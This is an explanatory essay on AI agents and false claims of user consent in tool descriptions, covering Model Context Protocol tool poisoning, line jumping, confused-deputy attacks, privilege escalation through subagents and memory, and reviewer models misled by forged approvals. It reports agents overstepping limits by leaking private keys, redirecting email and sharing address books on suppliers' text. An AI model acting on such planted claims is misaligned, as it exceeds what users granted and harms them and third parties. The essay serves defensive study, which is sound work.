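# When a tool's description says the user has already approved: false claims of consent in AI agents, and checking permission at the point of action

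## How agents read tool descriptions and how users give permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools until it finishes or stops. A tool is a piece of software that does something specific, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or running a command on the user's computer. The model cannot run tools itself. It produces text, some of which is a request to run a named tool with certain inputs. The host is a separate program, the application in front of the user, such as a coding editor or a desktop chat program. It assembles the text that the model reads, finds the tool calls in the model's output, carries them out and adds the results to the conversation.

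To choose between tools, the model relies mainly on descriptions of what each one does. The tool's supplier writes the description and can put almost anything in it, including a statement that the user has already agreed to something, such as sharing certain files or making payments without further confirmation. If the statement is false and the model acts on it, the agent may go beyond what the user permitted. How serious this problem is depends on how descriptions reach the model and where a user's permission comes from.

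### One exchange between a host and a server

Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Hosts use it to get tools and their descriptions from outside programs called servers, which may well run on the user's own machine. A host can connect to many servers at once, with a separate connection to each. When the project released a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

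The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a weather service. The host sends the server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns a list of tools. Each entry has a name (here "weather_current"), a title to display to users, a description (here one line stating that the tool gets the current weather for any location) and an input schema, which formally defines the inputs. The weather tool's inputs are a required location and an optional choice of units. The host sends the same request to every other connected server and merges the responses into one registry, which it makes available to the model.

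The user's question about the weather comes in only at this point. The model matches it to the tool's description and writes a call with the tool's name and the inputs "San Francisco" and "imperial". The host intercepts the call, works out which server the tool belongs to and sends that server a "tools/call" request. The server returns a line of text with a temperature of 68°F, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to use in its answer.

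The model receives tool descriptions before it calls any tool, and usually before the user has asked for anything. Hosts with many servers can load descriptions when needed, but the model still has to read a tool's description before it can sensibly call that tool. A description can therefore affect what the agent does even if the agent never uses the tool.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that a tool's description is free text with no length limit, no restrictions on content and no machine-readable security information. The paper adds that the software frameworks developers use to build agents copy the description word for word into the model's context (all the text the model has before it). The notes on individual inputs inside the schema are equally unrestricted, as are the results that tools return, though those arrive only after a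 call.

Tool descriptions are meant to influence the model. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools advises suppliers to use them for facts that the model should act on. For example, if a shopping tool discards baskets after 24 hours, the supplier should say so in the description. The design depends on the model relying on such statements, but statements that it ought to doubt reach it through the same channel.

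The supplier writes a tool's description, never the user. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who controls a server and can write anything in its descriptions, but who cannot alter the user's messages, the host's standing instructions to the model, the framework's code or the model itself. Such an attacker does not need to break into anything, because people install servers from public registries and packages, or get them through a shared configuration file, and the descriptions are included.

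### Credential, grant and approval prompt

Suppose a user connects an agent to her mailbox and asks it to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to one colleague. During set-up, the mail service gave the host an access token, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof that the holder may act for her account. The token lets the agent read all her messages and write to any address, although she only asked it to send one document to one person.

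The token is a credential, which determines what the agent is technically able to do. Her request is a grant, a permission that the user really gave, with an action (send), an object (the minutes), conditions (to this colleague) and a duration (this once). Mail services do not routinely issue tokens for a single document and a single recipient, so the credential is nearly always broader than the grant. Engineers blur the difference by calling the powers attached to a token "granted scopes". Under MCP, a server may show the agent only the tools that those scopes allow, but that list still reflects the credential and contains no information about what the user wanted done this afternoon.

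A credential can be valid even though the user never granted it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance for developers describes an attack on servers that connect agents to a third-party service. The attacker registers a program with the intermediate server and lists an address they control as the destination for authorization codes. When the user's code is sent there, the attacker exchanges it for access tokens. The third-party service accepts these tokens because they are genuine, so the attacker can act as the user without the user's approval. The guidance's remedy is to obtain the user's consent separately for each program before the third-party authorization begins.

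An approval prompt is a dialog in which the host shows the user a pending call and asks for a yes or a no. It is one way to obtain a grant; the user can also give one through a request in plain words or a choice in a settings menu. Servers can ask the user too, through a procedure that MCP calls elicitation. In the July 2026 version, a server that needs an answer partway through a call returns a message requesting it, and the host repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the release announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase said this could be used to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. A supplier with an honest need for consent can therefore ask for it instead of writing in a tool description that the user has already given it.

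The Model Context Protocol does not clearly require hosts to prompt the user before every tool call. Its *Specification* (2025) says that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but it also says that words such as "must" are binding only in capital letters, and this "must" is in lower case. The specification also acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce the principle. The closest rule on the project's page about tools is a recommendation that a person should always be able to refuse a call and that applications should present confirmation prompts. The project's architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's decisions, so in practice the host decides whether to prompt.

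Some hosts let the supplier's statements influence whether they ask the user for permission. A tool definition can carry annotations, which are short yes-or-no labels the supplier uses to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that a host might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked read-only. They added that this makes sense only if the host has reason to believe the label, since a supplier can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. Hosts must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An annotation describes the tool, not the user, so it is not a claim of consent, but it can have a similar effect because the host may rely on it instead of asking the user.

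A user who clicks yes on a confirmation prompt may not have approved what the agent does next. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a post by two researchers at the agent security company Invariant Labs, describes an experiment with Cursor, a widely used coding agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a server that appeared to offer only a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read private files, including keys that give access to other computers, and to pass the contents along in an extra input. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the private key that the call contained, so a user who clicked yes had agreed only to the addition.

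Prompts are also tiresome, and users often want fewer of them. A standing permission is a grant that the host stores for reuse, such as "always allow this tool". *Jumping the line*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the examples of Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, coding environments where users can let commands run without approving each one. How long a standing permission lasts is a design choice. mcp4h, a small project that proposes permission rules on top of MCP, would let the host store an approval for a whole session or a single request, and would give the model no control over any part of the procedure. Installing a server can also act as a standing permission, though a very vague one. The MCP maintainers report that most hosts trust a server because the user installed it, and draw no further distinctions.

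Standing permissions make a false claim of consent believable, because users often have agreed in advance. But the real agreements are in the host's settings or the user's own messages, and a tool supplier writes neither.

### Tool poisoning and claimed approval

In the Invariant Labs post of 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer also named the attack "tool poisoning" and defined it as an attack in which an MCP tool description contains malicious instructions that are invisible to users but visible to the model. Users don't see the instructions because many hosts show them a shortened description or none, while the model receives the whole text. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer warned that a supplier can change a description after the user has approved the tool.

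Later that month Trail of Bits described the same weakness and called it "line jumping". MCP requires consent when the agent calls a tool, on the assumption that a tool can do harm only then. But the host loads the tool's description as soon as it connects, so a server can influence the model without ever being called. The firm's researchers wrote a description containing a false technical claim about the user's operating system. A model that accepted the claim would add a certain prefix to every command it ran, which would let other accounts on the machine read and overwrite the user's home directory. The researchers report that the applications and models they tried, including Claude Desktop, complied. The post shows that the attack can work, but it gives no counts, so its success rate is unknown.

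Claimed approval is the special case in which text that the user did not write states that the user has already permitted something, instead of giving the model an order. For example, a note-taking tool's description might include, among ordinary remarks about its use, a statement that the user agreed at installation to let the tool forward attachments to the supplier. The statement contains no command for the model to obey or refuse, but the model may believe it and forward an attachment, thinking that this respects the user's wishes.

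Such a description might not count as poisoned under Invariant Labs' definition, which covers malicious instructions. That definition seems too narrow. The invented operating system worked largely as a false statement of fact, and a false statement about consent can affect the model's reasoning in the same way. Tool poisoning is better defined as putting instructions or false statements in a tool's description or other metadata to steer the agent. A claim of approval need not be malicious. A supplier who thinks that installing a tool amounts to consent could write one in good faith, and the agent would still exceed what the user had permitted.

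Researchers have mostly not treated claimed approval as a separate category. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for tool poisoning, recommends that an effective poisoned description include a condition that triggers the action, the action itself and a plausible justification for it. Claimed approval could serve as the justification, but the worked examples use others, such as security checks and the secure routing of email. Shaikh and Montaruli sort poisoning attacks into 25 classes, none of them named for a claim of consent. The nearest is "authority spoofing", in which the model accepts a false mark of authority. The demonstrations of April 2025 relied on technical necessity and, in the case of Trail of Bits, on regulatory compliance as well. They are good evidence that a supplier's text can steer an agent, but only indirect evidence about claims of approval.

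The harm here is capability escalation, in which an agent uses access it already has for a purpose or an object that the user never agreed to. It differs from what security engineers call "privilege escalation", which means gaining access one did not have. In the mailbox example, sending the minutes to a second address or attaching the rest of the folder would be capability escalation, even though the agent's token covers both.

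Invariant Labs' second experiment had this form. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server that again offered only an addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. When the user asked for an email to a named person, the agent sent it to the attacker, and the change was visible in the log only in the inputs of the call itself. The credential was valid, the tool was trusted, and the user had asked to send an email, so only the recipient was wrong. In all of Wang and colleagues' test cases, too, a legitimate tool does the damage and the poisoned tool never runs. They chose this design partly because a permission system would probably restrict a new and untrusted tool but allow a familiar one.

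## Why a statement that the user approved does not grant permission

In Invariant Labs' experiment with the misdirected email, the agent had a valid credential and lacked only the user's permission to write to that recipient. A claimed approval cannot supply that permission, although it seems to. The reason comes from access control, the part of computer security that covers who may do what to which resource.

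### What a grant contains and who can issue it

A grant has five parts: an issuer, an action, an object, conditions and an expiry. In the earlier mailbox example, the user permits the agent to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting, only to the named colleague, and the permission expires after one email. Changing any part produces a different grant, which the user would have to give separately.

The action, object, conditions and expiry describe what a permission covers, but the permission exists only if its issuer has authority over the object. A weather company has authority over its own service, so its tool description can permit anyone to query its data, but it can't grant permission over the user's mail.

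When the user tells her assistant "yes, send it", her words create the permission. A supplier who writes that she said yes is only reporting that she did, and the report may be true or false. A tool's description can therefore include all five parts of a grant without giving permission. The supplier is also an unreliable source, because it may gain from the data or payment in question and usually writes the description before the user has installed the tool or decided anything about it.

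Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an imaginary firm that lets an agent send documents by email. The firm's policy requires a grant from an authorization server, a separate program that issues and records permissions, for every external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does), and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. Zhao counts one email as a violation because the server has no matching grant, even though the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under the user's account. The paper cites a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A tool description's claim that the user approved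 is weaker evidence than that confirmation, which at least records that something happened on the user's account.

### The confused deputy

A credential that allows more than the user granted would do no harm if the agent used it only for the user's purposes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of a program that used its access for someone else's purpose. In it, Hardy, an operating system designer, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

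Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Customers who used it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in the system directory, and the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

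Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having authority from both the customer who ran it and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The engineers added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use "capabilities", in a technical sense unrelated to capability escalation. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability instead of a file name, so a customer without one for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

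An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's token, as the compiler held its licence, and it reads text from suppliers who have no access of their own. That text can lead the agent to open the user's address book. The contacts service receives the same valid token whether the user's request or a supplier's text prompted the call. The model may also be unable to tell which one prompted it, because the host merges text from several authors into one context.

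A false claim of approval differs from the Tymshare case, in which the customer supplied only a file name and did not claim that the billing department had agreed. The compiler also had no judgment that such a claim could mislead. An agent can consider whether the user would want a particular action, which ought to make it safer than a compiler, but a false claim of approval misleads it about what the user wants.

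Current advice to tool suppliers also distinguishes naming a thing from having permission to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes handles, such as the identifier of a shopping basket, that the model passes from one call to the next. Servers that authenticate their callers should treat a handle only as a name and check the caller's authorization on every call.

The security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration of a confused deputy in an AI system. Its medical assistant had a tool that fetched patients' records by number without checking who was asking, so a logged-in patient could get another patient's history by typing that patient's number. The firm then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions limiting it to the current patient. This blocked the direct request, but the model still fetched other patients' records when the user gave it a web page containing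 a hidden request for them. The attack failed once the tool itself compared the requested number with the user's login session. Quarkslab used an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and gives no success rates, so the demonstration illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

Quarkslab's repair works because one patient has no right to see another's records. It would not help a user whose agent is about to send her own address book to a supplier, because a session check would confirm that the contacts are hers and let the agent read them. In that case, the system also needs to check what she agreed to.

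### Invented, stretched and inherited approvals

Claimed approvals relate to what the user actually did in different ways, and this affects how an agent or a host could discover that a claim is false.

An invented approval is one that never happened. The note-taking tool's claim about forwarding attachments would be an example if nobody had asked the user. She would have issued no grant, so a search of her messages and the host's settings would find nothing.

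A stretched approval starts from a real grant and alters one or more of its parts. Suppose a user lets an assistant read this week's calendar. A supplier might present that as consent to edit the calendar (another action), to read her contacts (another object) or to keep reading the calendar next month (a later expiry). This is probably the hardest kind of false claim for a model to spot, because a model that checks the conversation will find that the user's own words partly support it. Comparing the claimed approval with the original part by part would expose the change, if the host recorded the original in enough detail.

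An inherited approval is consent that the user supposedly gave to another tool, to another agent or in an earlier session. The claim of approval is false if the user never gave that consent, or if the consent doesn't extend to the tool that now relies on it. For example, a user who lets her bank's tool see her salary has not also agreed to let a budgeting tool see it. The same principle appears in MCP's security guidance, under which intermediate servers must obtain consent separately for each program.

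### A calendar and an address book

Suppose a user wants to meet her colleague Dana for an hour this week and lets her assistant read her calendar to find a time. The host is also connected to a scheduling tool from an outside supplier. The tool's description contains accurate notes about date formats, along with a false statement that the user agreed at setup to share her address book.

| Part of the grant | What the user gave | What the supplier asserts |
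|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The user | The user |
| Action | Read | Share with the supplier |
| Object | Her calendar | Her address book |
| Conditions | To find a free hour with Dana | None |
| Expiry | When the assistant has found the hour | None |

The statement is already in the model's context when the user makes her request. The model reads the calendar, which she allowed, and sensibly chooses the scheduling tool. It then needs to know which Dana she means. Looking up one entry in the address book is arguably part of the request, and a careful human assistant would do it without asking. But the scheduling tool also has an optional input for contacts, and the statement in its description seems to give the model permission to fill that input with the whole address book.

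The model wrongly infers from the tool's description that the user agreed, and then wrongly infers that her agreement covers this call, so it has no reason to ask her. It calls the host's ordinary contacts tool, which returns every entry because the token covers them all, and passes the entries to the scheduling tool. If the user once chose "always allow" for both tools, the host shows no prompt.

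The supplier's server then returns a free hour on Thursday, and the user sees a correct answer to her question. The answer does not show that the agent has sent several hundred people's details to an outside company, which neither she nor those people agreed to.

If the setup screen never asked for access to anything, the supplier made up the approval. If it asked only for access to the calendar, the supplier has exaggerated a real approval. The model cannot tell from the description whether either of these happened or whether the user did agree.

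### How much the claim proves

The statement could still be evidence that the user approved. If suppliers rarely claimed consent they didn't have, an agent would have some reason to believe them. The strength of that reason depends on how often the statement appears when the user has not approved.

Zhao proves that if the records would be identical whether a claim was true or false, an auditor who reads only those records can safely conclude only that the claim is undecidable. Tool descriptions often create the same problem. A supplier usually writes one description for all its customers, and under the current MCP rules a server's list of tools must not vary between connections, although it may vary with the credentials presented. The description will therefore normally be the same for a user who agreed to share her contacts and a user who refused.

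Across many different tools, the statement might carry a little information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 5% of users have agreed to share their address books with a tool of this kind, and that the claim appears in 50% of the cases where the user agreed and 25% of the cases where she did not. The probability that a user agreed, given that the claim appears, is then

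(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.025 ÷ 0.2625 ≈ 9.5%.

Suppose 200 of 4,000 users agreed, and 100 of those 200 have a tool whose description contains the claim that they did. Of the 3,800 who did not agree, 950 have a tool with the same claim. Only 100 of the 1,050 users with such a tool therefore agreed. If suppliers made the claim in half of cases whether or not the user had agreed, the probability that a user with such a tool had agreed would stay at 5%, and the claim would be worthless as evidence.

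Whether 9.5% is enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose a wrong disclosure does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, and let *p* be the probability that the user agreed. Sharing does more good than harm on average only if *p* > 20(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to exceed 20/21, or about 95.2%. To raise a 5% probability that far, the claim would have to be 380 times as common where users had agreed as where they had not. If it appeared in half of the cases where users had agreed, it could appear in no more than about one in 760 of the others. A sentence that takes no effort to write is unlikely to be that reliable. It would become less reliable if agents acted on it, because dishonest suppliers would then have more reason to include it.

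Even if 60% of users had agreed, the same evidence would raise the probability only to 75%, well below the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the option of asking. If the harm of interrupting the user is a tenth of the benefit of a correct disclosure, and she answers accurately, *p* must be above 99.5% for sharing without asking to be the better choice.

A stricter view holds that the probability of consent doesn't matter, because even a 99% chance that the user agreed is not an agreement. This seems too strict as a general rule. People word requests loosely, and an agent that inferred nothing from them would be of little use. It could not even look up Dana's entry. But that inference starts from the words of the user, who can grant permission. The supplier's statement is evidence from someone who cannot grant it and may profit from it. Both views therefore give the same answer for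 the address book, and they differ only where a better source provides strong evidence of consent.

### When the supplier is telling the truth

Honest suppliers also mention consent in tool descriptions. A scheduling company might ask during installation whether to share contacts, then record the answer there so the agent does not ask again. An agent that ignored the statement entirely would annoy a user who had already decided.

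The host can use the statement as a reason to look for a record of permission, such as a setting, a stored approval or an entry on an authorization server, without accepting the statement itself as permission. If the host finds a record that covers the call, the permission comes from that record and would exist without the supplier's statement. If it finds none, it can ask the user, which takes her a few seconds and prevents a dishonest supplier from gaining anything by a false claim.

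If the supplier built the installation screen and keeps the only log of the answers, the host is still relying on the supplier's word. One of Zhao's emails has better support, from records written by three separate systems. The agent logged a reference to a grant, the authorization server logged the user's approval of that grant for that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway logged a matching delivery four seconds after the approval.

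The host's own log is a reasonable check on a supplier, but someone auditing the host would want more. Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's host kept about itself. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, detected none of them, while a log kept outside the host detected all 28. The chain only reveals changes made after an entry is written, so it can't show that an entry was false from the start or that the host never wrote one.

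Checking records does not require a prompt for every action. Under the policy in Zhao's example, a person can approve one grant that lists several documents for the same recipient. Even a complete record cannot establish what the person understood when she approved the grant.

### Published rules on who can give consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules on consent do not specifically address a server's claims about the user. In its overview of the specification, the MCP project advises hosts to treat "descriptions of tool behavior" as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The binding rule covers only annotations, so free-text descriptions get the weaker, lower-case "should". A statement that the user agreed to something is not really a description of the tool's behaviour, so a literal reader could conclude that neither rule covers it. The exception for trusted servers also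 fits poorly, because even when a host has good reason to trust a server's account of its own tools, the server is not an authority on what the user decided.

The rules on user data are closer to the calendar example. Under the 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, hosts must obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to servers, although this "must" is also in the non-binding lower case. The protocol's page on tools recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. In the example, the user would have seen her address book in the call. Similarly, in a draft extension for file transfers described on the project's blog, the host gets the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, the decision follows a policy for the agent. Neither procedure relies on the supplier's account of what the user wants.

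Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents on how their models should treat instructions from different sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. It lists three "principals" whose instructions the model should give weight to, which are Anthropic, operators (typically businesses that build products on the model) and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and the model should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands it has to follow. The same applies to output from a subagent, which is another instance of the model working under the first. By that rule, an approval relayed by a subagent is a report that someone approved, and the receiving agent still has to decide whether to believe it.

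Anthropic says a model should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in the user's turn that is presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic. The model can be less wary if following the text would make it more cautious. The same asymmetry makes sense for claims of consent. If a supplier falsely writes that the user wants to confirm every payment, an agent that believes it will ask some unnecessary questions, whereas a false statement that she doesn't want to confirm payments may lead the agent to spend her money without asking. Anthropic also does not let operators give users more trust than operators have themselves. By the same reasoning, a tool supplier who is neither an operator nor a user has no authority to pass on, because it is not a principal.

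OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which helps the model decide which one to follow when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the levels in the second version from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The first version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume that tool outputs and quoted text contain untrusted data, and to treat instructions in them as information. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 edition that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

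It is less clear how these rules apply to tool descriptions. Anthropic's list and the first Model Spec both mention tool results, which arrive after a call, but a description reaches the model before any call, as part of the host's setup. Anthropic's category also includes "other content" that a principal provides, which is broad enough to cover descriptions but does not mention them. In addition, a claim of approval need not contain an instruction. It can be worded as information about the user, and information is what the rules say a model should treat instructions from tools as. A model could therefore follow the rules by not obeying instructions in a description, yet still treat a false report of the user's approval as true.

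## How a claim gains authority on its way through the agent's context

A false claim that the user approved something is easiest to doubt while the model can see that a supplier wrote it. But agents copy, shorten and pass on what they read, so the claim can later appear in the agent's own notes, or in a message that looks like the user's, with nothing to show where it came from.

### One sequence with many authors

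At each step, the host gives the model a single sequence of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, tool descriptions, the model's earlier output, the results of calls and any stored notes the host retrieved. Special markers label each part as system text, a user message, the model's own output or a tool result. AI companies train models to trust system and user text more than tool results, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Context Gets Root*. Ordinary training data has a similar effect, because in recorded conversations the model usually does what system and user messages request.

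This training makes a model more likely to respect the markers, but it does not enforce them the way an operating system enforces file permissions, so the model can still act on a sentence in the wrong part of the sequence. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) cites an earlier study in which separate system and user roles did not make models reliably prioritize one over the other.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and used them to build probes, which measure from a model's internal activity which role it attributes text to. Writing style and role markers affected the same internal features, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. If this also holds for tool descriptions, a sentence that a tool's supplier writes in a user's style could gain some of the user's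 authority.

Recent coding agents are harder to fool this way. He and colleagues tried text that imitated the model's own reasoning and text formatted to look like a user message. Neither achieved any of the 13 malicious objectives on five of the six hosts. On the sixth, Gemini CLI, the imitated reasoning achieved four and the fake user message three. The markers therefore have considerable influence, so it is more serious when the host itself applies the wrong one.

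### Origin level and presented level

He and colleagues call this error instruction privilege escalation. They rank text at three levels, with tool lowest, user above it and "system-effective" at the top. The top level covers system prompts and any other text that the host places above ordinary user messages. For a piece of content *c*, the origin level *P*(*c*) is the level at which *c* first enters the agent, and it never changes. The host assigns a presented level each time it builds a new context for a model. If *P*ₖ(*c*) is the presented level after the host has carried the content through *k* such contexts, escalation occurs when

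*P*ₖ(*c*) > *P*(*c*).

The model sees only the presented level, so it can follow its training perfectly and still obey the wrong author.

Suppose the scheduling tool from the earlier example returns a result stating that the user agreed to share her contacts. The main agent hands the rest of the job to a subagent and repeats the claim in the subagent's instructions without attributing it to the tool. The host then starts a new conversation for the subagent and presents those instructions as a user message, so the claim is now marked as coming from the user instead of a tool. Either change could mislead the subagent by itself, and together they leave it no sign that a supplier was involved.

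This is tool-to-user escalation, which can also happen when an agent saves a long-running goal or schedules a task for later, because some hosts send the saved text back to the model as a user message. In tool-to-system escalation, the content ends up in a configuration that the host loads above user messages, such as the standing instructions of a custom subagent. The content can affect every later task that uses that configuration.

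The definition depends on the level at which text first reaches the model, regardless of who wrote it. An AGENTS.md project file, for example, enters at user level in Codex and at system-effective level in Kimi and OpenCode. He and colleagues do not give a level for tool descriptions, but the closest item they list, the metadata of an installed skill (a package of instructions for the agent), enters at the top level. If a host presents a supplier's tool description at that level from the start, a false claim of consent in it involves no escalation, because its level never rises. A host that prevented every escalation could therefore remain open to false claims in tool descriptions.

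Escalation also does not necessarily lead to harm. The term, as He and colleagues define it, covers only the increase in privilege, whether or not the model acts on the content or harm follows. In their tests, a subagent occasionally inspected a script and asked the user for confirmation even though the instruction to run it had arrived as a user message.

### Escalation in six coding agents

He and colleagues tested how often agents act by putting malicious material in a code repository and having each agent set up a simple to-do application from it. The attacks had 13 objectives, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and opening remote access to the machine. The harmful code was visible, so a model that read it could recognise what it did. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each objective.

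The researchers first tested the malicious instructions at tool level as a baseline, presenting them as a required security check in the style of MCPTox. They then induced the main agent to delegate the same work to a subagent, which received it as a user message. In a third test, the instructions reached the system-effective level and stated the malicious behaviour openly. The table shows results with no review of the agent's actions.

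| Host and model | Objectives achieved at tool level | Success per attempt, tool-to-user | Objectives achieved, tool-to-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 0 of 13 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 7 of 13 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 8 of 13 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 11 of 13 |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 7 of 13 |
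| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 13 of 13 |

With tool-to-user escalation, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all six hosts within the permitted attempts. Most failed attempts failed before escalation, when the main agent did not delegate. Once the content reached user level, the attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Tool-to-system escalation was less reliable when the instructions openly described the harm, and Claude Code refused every time. When the instructions pointed to a separate script containing the harmful part, the attacks achieved every objective on every host.

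Three of the hosts, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, can have a second model review each proposed action in place of the user. This reviewer reads the conversation to judge what the user wanted. It blocked all of the tool-level attacks, but after tool-to-user escalation the attacks again achieved all 13 objectives on all three hosts. In one case on Codex, the delegated text included a statement accepting the risk of starting a server that let outsiders run commands. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it; the main agent had written the message, following a file that the attacker controlled.

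That case is the closest of these experiments to a claimed approval in a tool description, because a safeguard allowed the action based on a statement of consent that the user never made. However, the attacker controlled repository files, not a tool's description.

Delegation also changes more than the marker, because a subagent starts with a fresh conversation and has not read the files that made the main agent suspicious. Some of the effect may therefore come from missing context. The tests with saved goals and scheduled tasks partly address this objection. A saved goal comes back as a user message in later turns of the agent's own work, with no subagent involved, and attacks using saved goals also achieved all 13 objectives on Codex. Attacks using scheduled tasks achieved all 13 on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

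These results show that the route exists in widely used products, but not how often it harms users, because the researchers adapted their files to the models and could retry after a failure.

### Claims that lose their source in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. A model usually writes these notes by condensing a conversation into short statements. A statement such as "the user prefers morning meetings" can omit who said so. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a claim's source when models write memories. The study used 350 pairs of conversation histories. Each pair presented the same claim once from the user and once from a source that could not speak for the user, such as an outside report, a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely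 used memory systems.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some claims as if their source had more authority than it did. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and gave 17.8% too much authority. Roughly two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they kept had therefore gained authority. The models avoided the error mainly by omitting claims, which is unreliable protection. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, the share that gained authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty reduced it to 9.9%.

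The researchers then gave agents a memory and a task that depended on it. When the memory did not mention its source, the agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where it was prohibited and 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it. The similar rates make sense because nothing in the memory distinguished the two cases. Putting the source back into the wording reduced the rate of prohibited actions only to 40.5%. An agent may therefore act as if the user had made a claim even when the memory correctly attributes it to a tool. Adding a separate, correct label for what the memory could authorise reduced the rate to 2.7%.

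A false note can also sit in an agent's memory for some time before it causes harm. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied how models rewrite outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. In one set of tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% of attacks led to the unauthorised action, but 99.0% left a memory that misrepresented its source in this way. A test that counts only harmful actions would miss nearly all of these notes. The paper's results come mostly from small, older models whose memory-writing prompt did not ask them to track sources, so newer agents may do better.

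Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose that a claim in memory should have no more authority than its least authoritative supporting source, unless the platform itself recorded a confirmation by the same user for the same action and target. Under this rule, the phrase "user-confirmed" in a note has no effect without such a record.

Once a note is in memory, it can outweigh other parts of the context. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an attacker plant preferences about which tools to use, then cleared the conversation and gave the agent ordinary tasks. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 36 tools from each of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each tool had a safe version and a risky one. The agents never chose the risky version when there was no planted note or the note was harmless, but they chose it in 97.2% to 100% of cases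 when the note was malicious. Notes about the order of steps led the agents to break a required safety sequence in 52.8% to 69.4% of cases.

The agents' default instructions told them to give stored preferences priority, but on LangChain, without that wording, the success rate was still 94.4% for two of the models and 100% for the third. Labelling the risky tool as harmful in its name and description did not help much either. Summarising the conversation before saving it kept out more than a third of the malicious notes, but every note that got through still worked. Summaries can remove a false claim or, as in Zhan and colleagues' tests, keep the claim and remove its source.

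The planted notes expressed preferences and did not claim that the user had consented to anything. An attacker wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show how often false notes arise in ordinary use. But corrections in plain words did not last, and the agents returned to the risky tool on later tasks. This suggests that an agent would also be slow to question a false record of consent.

### False permissions without an attacker

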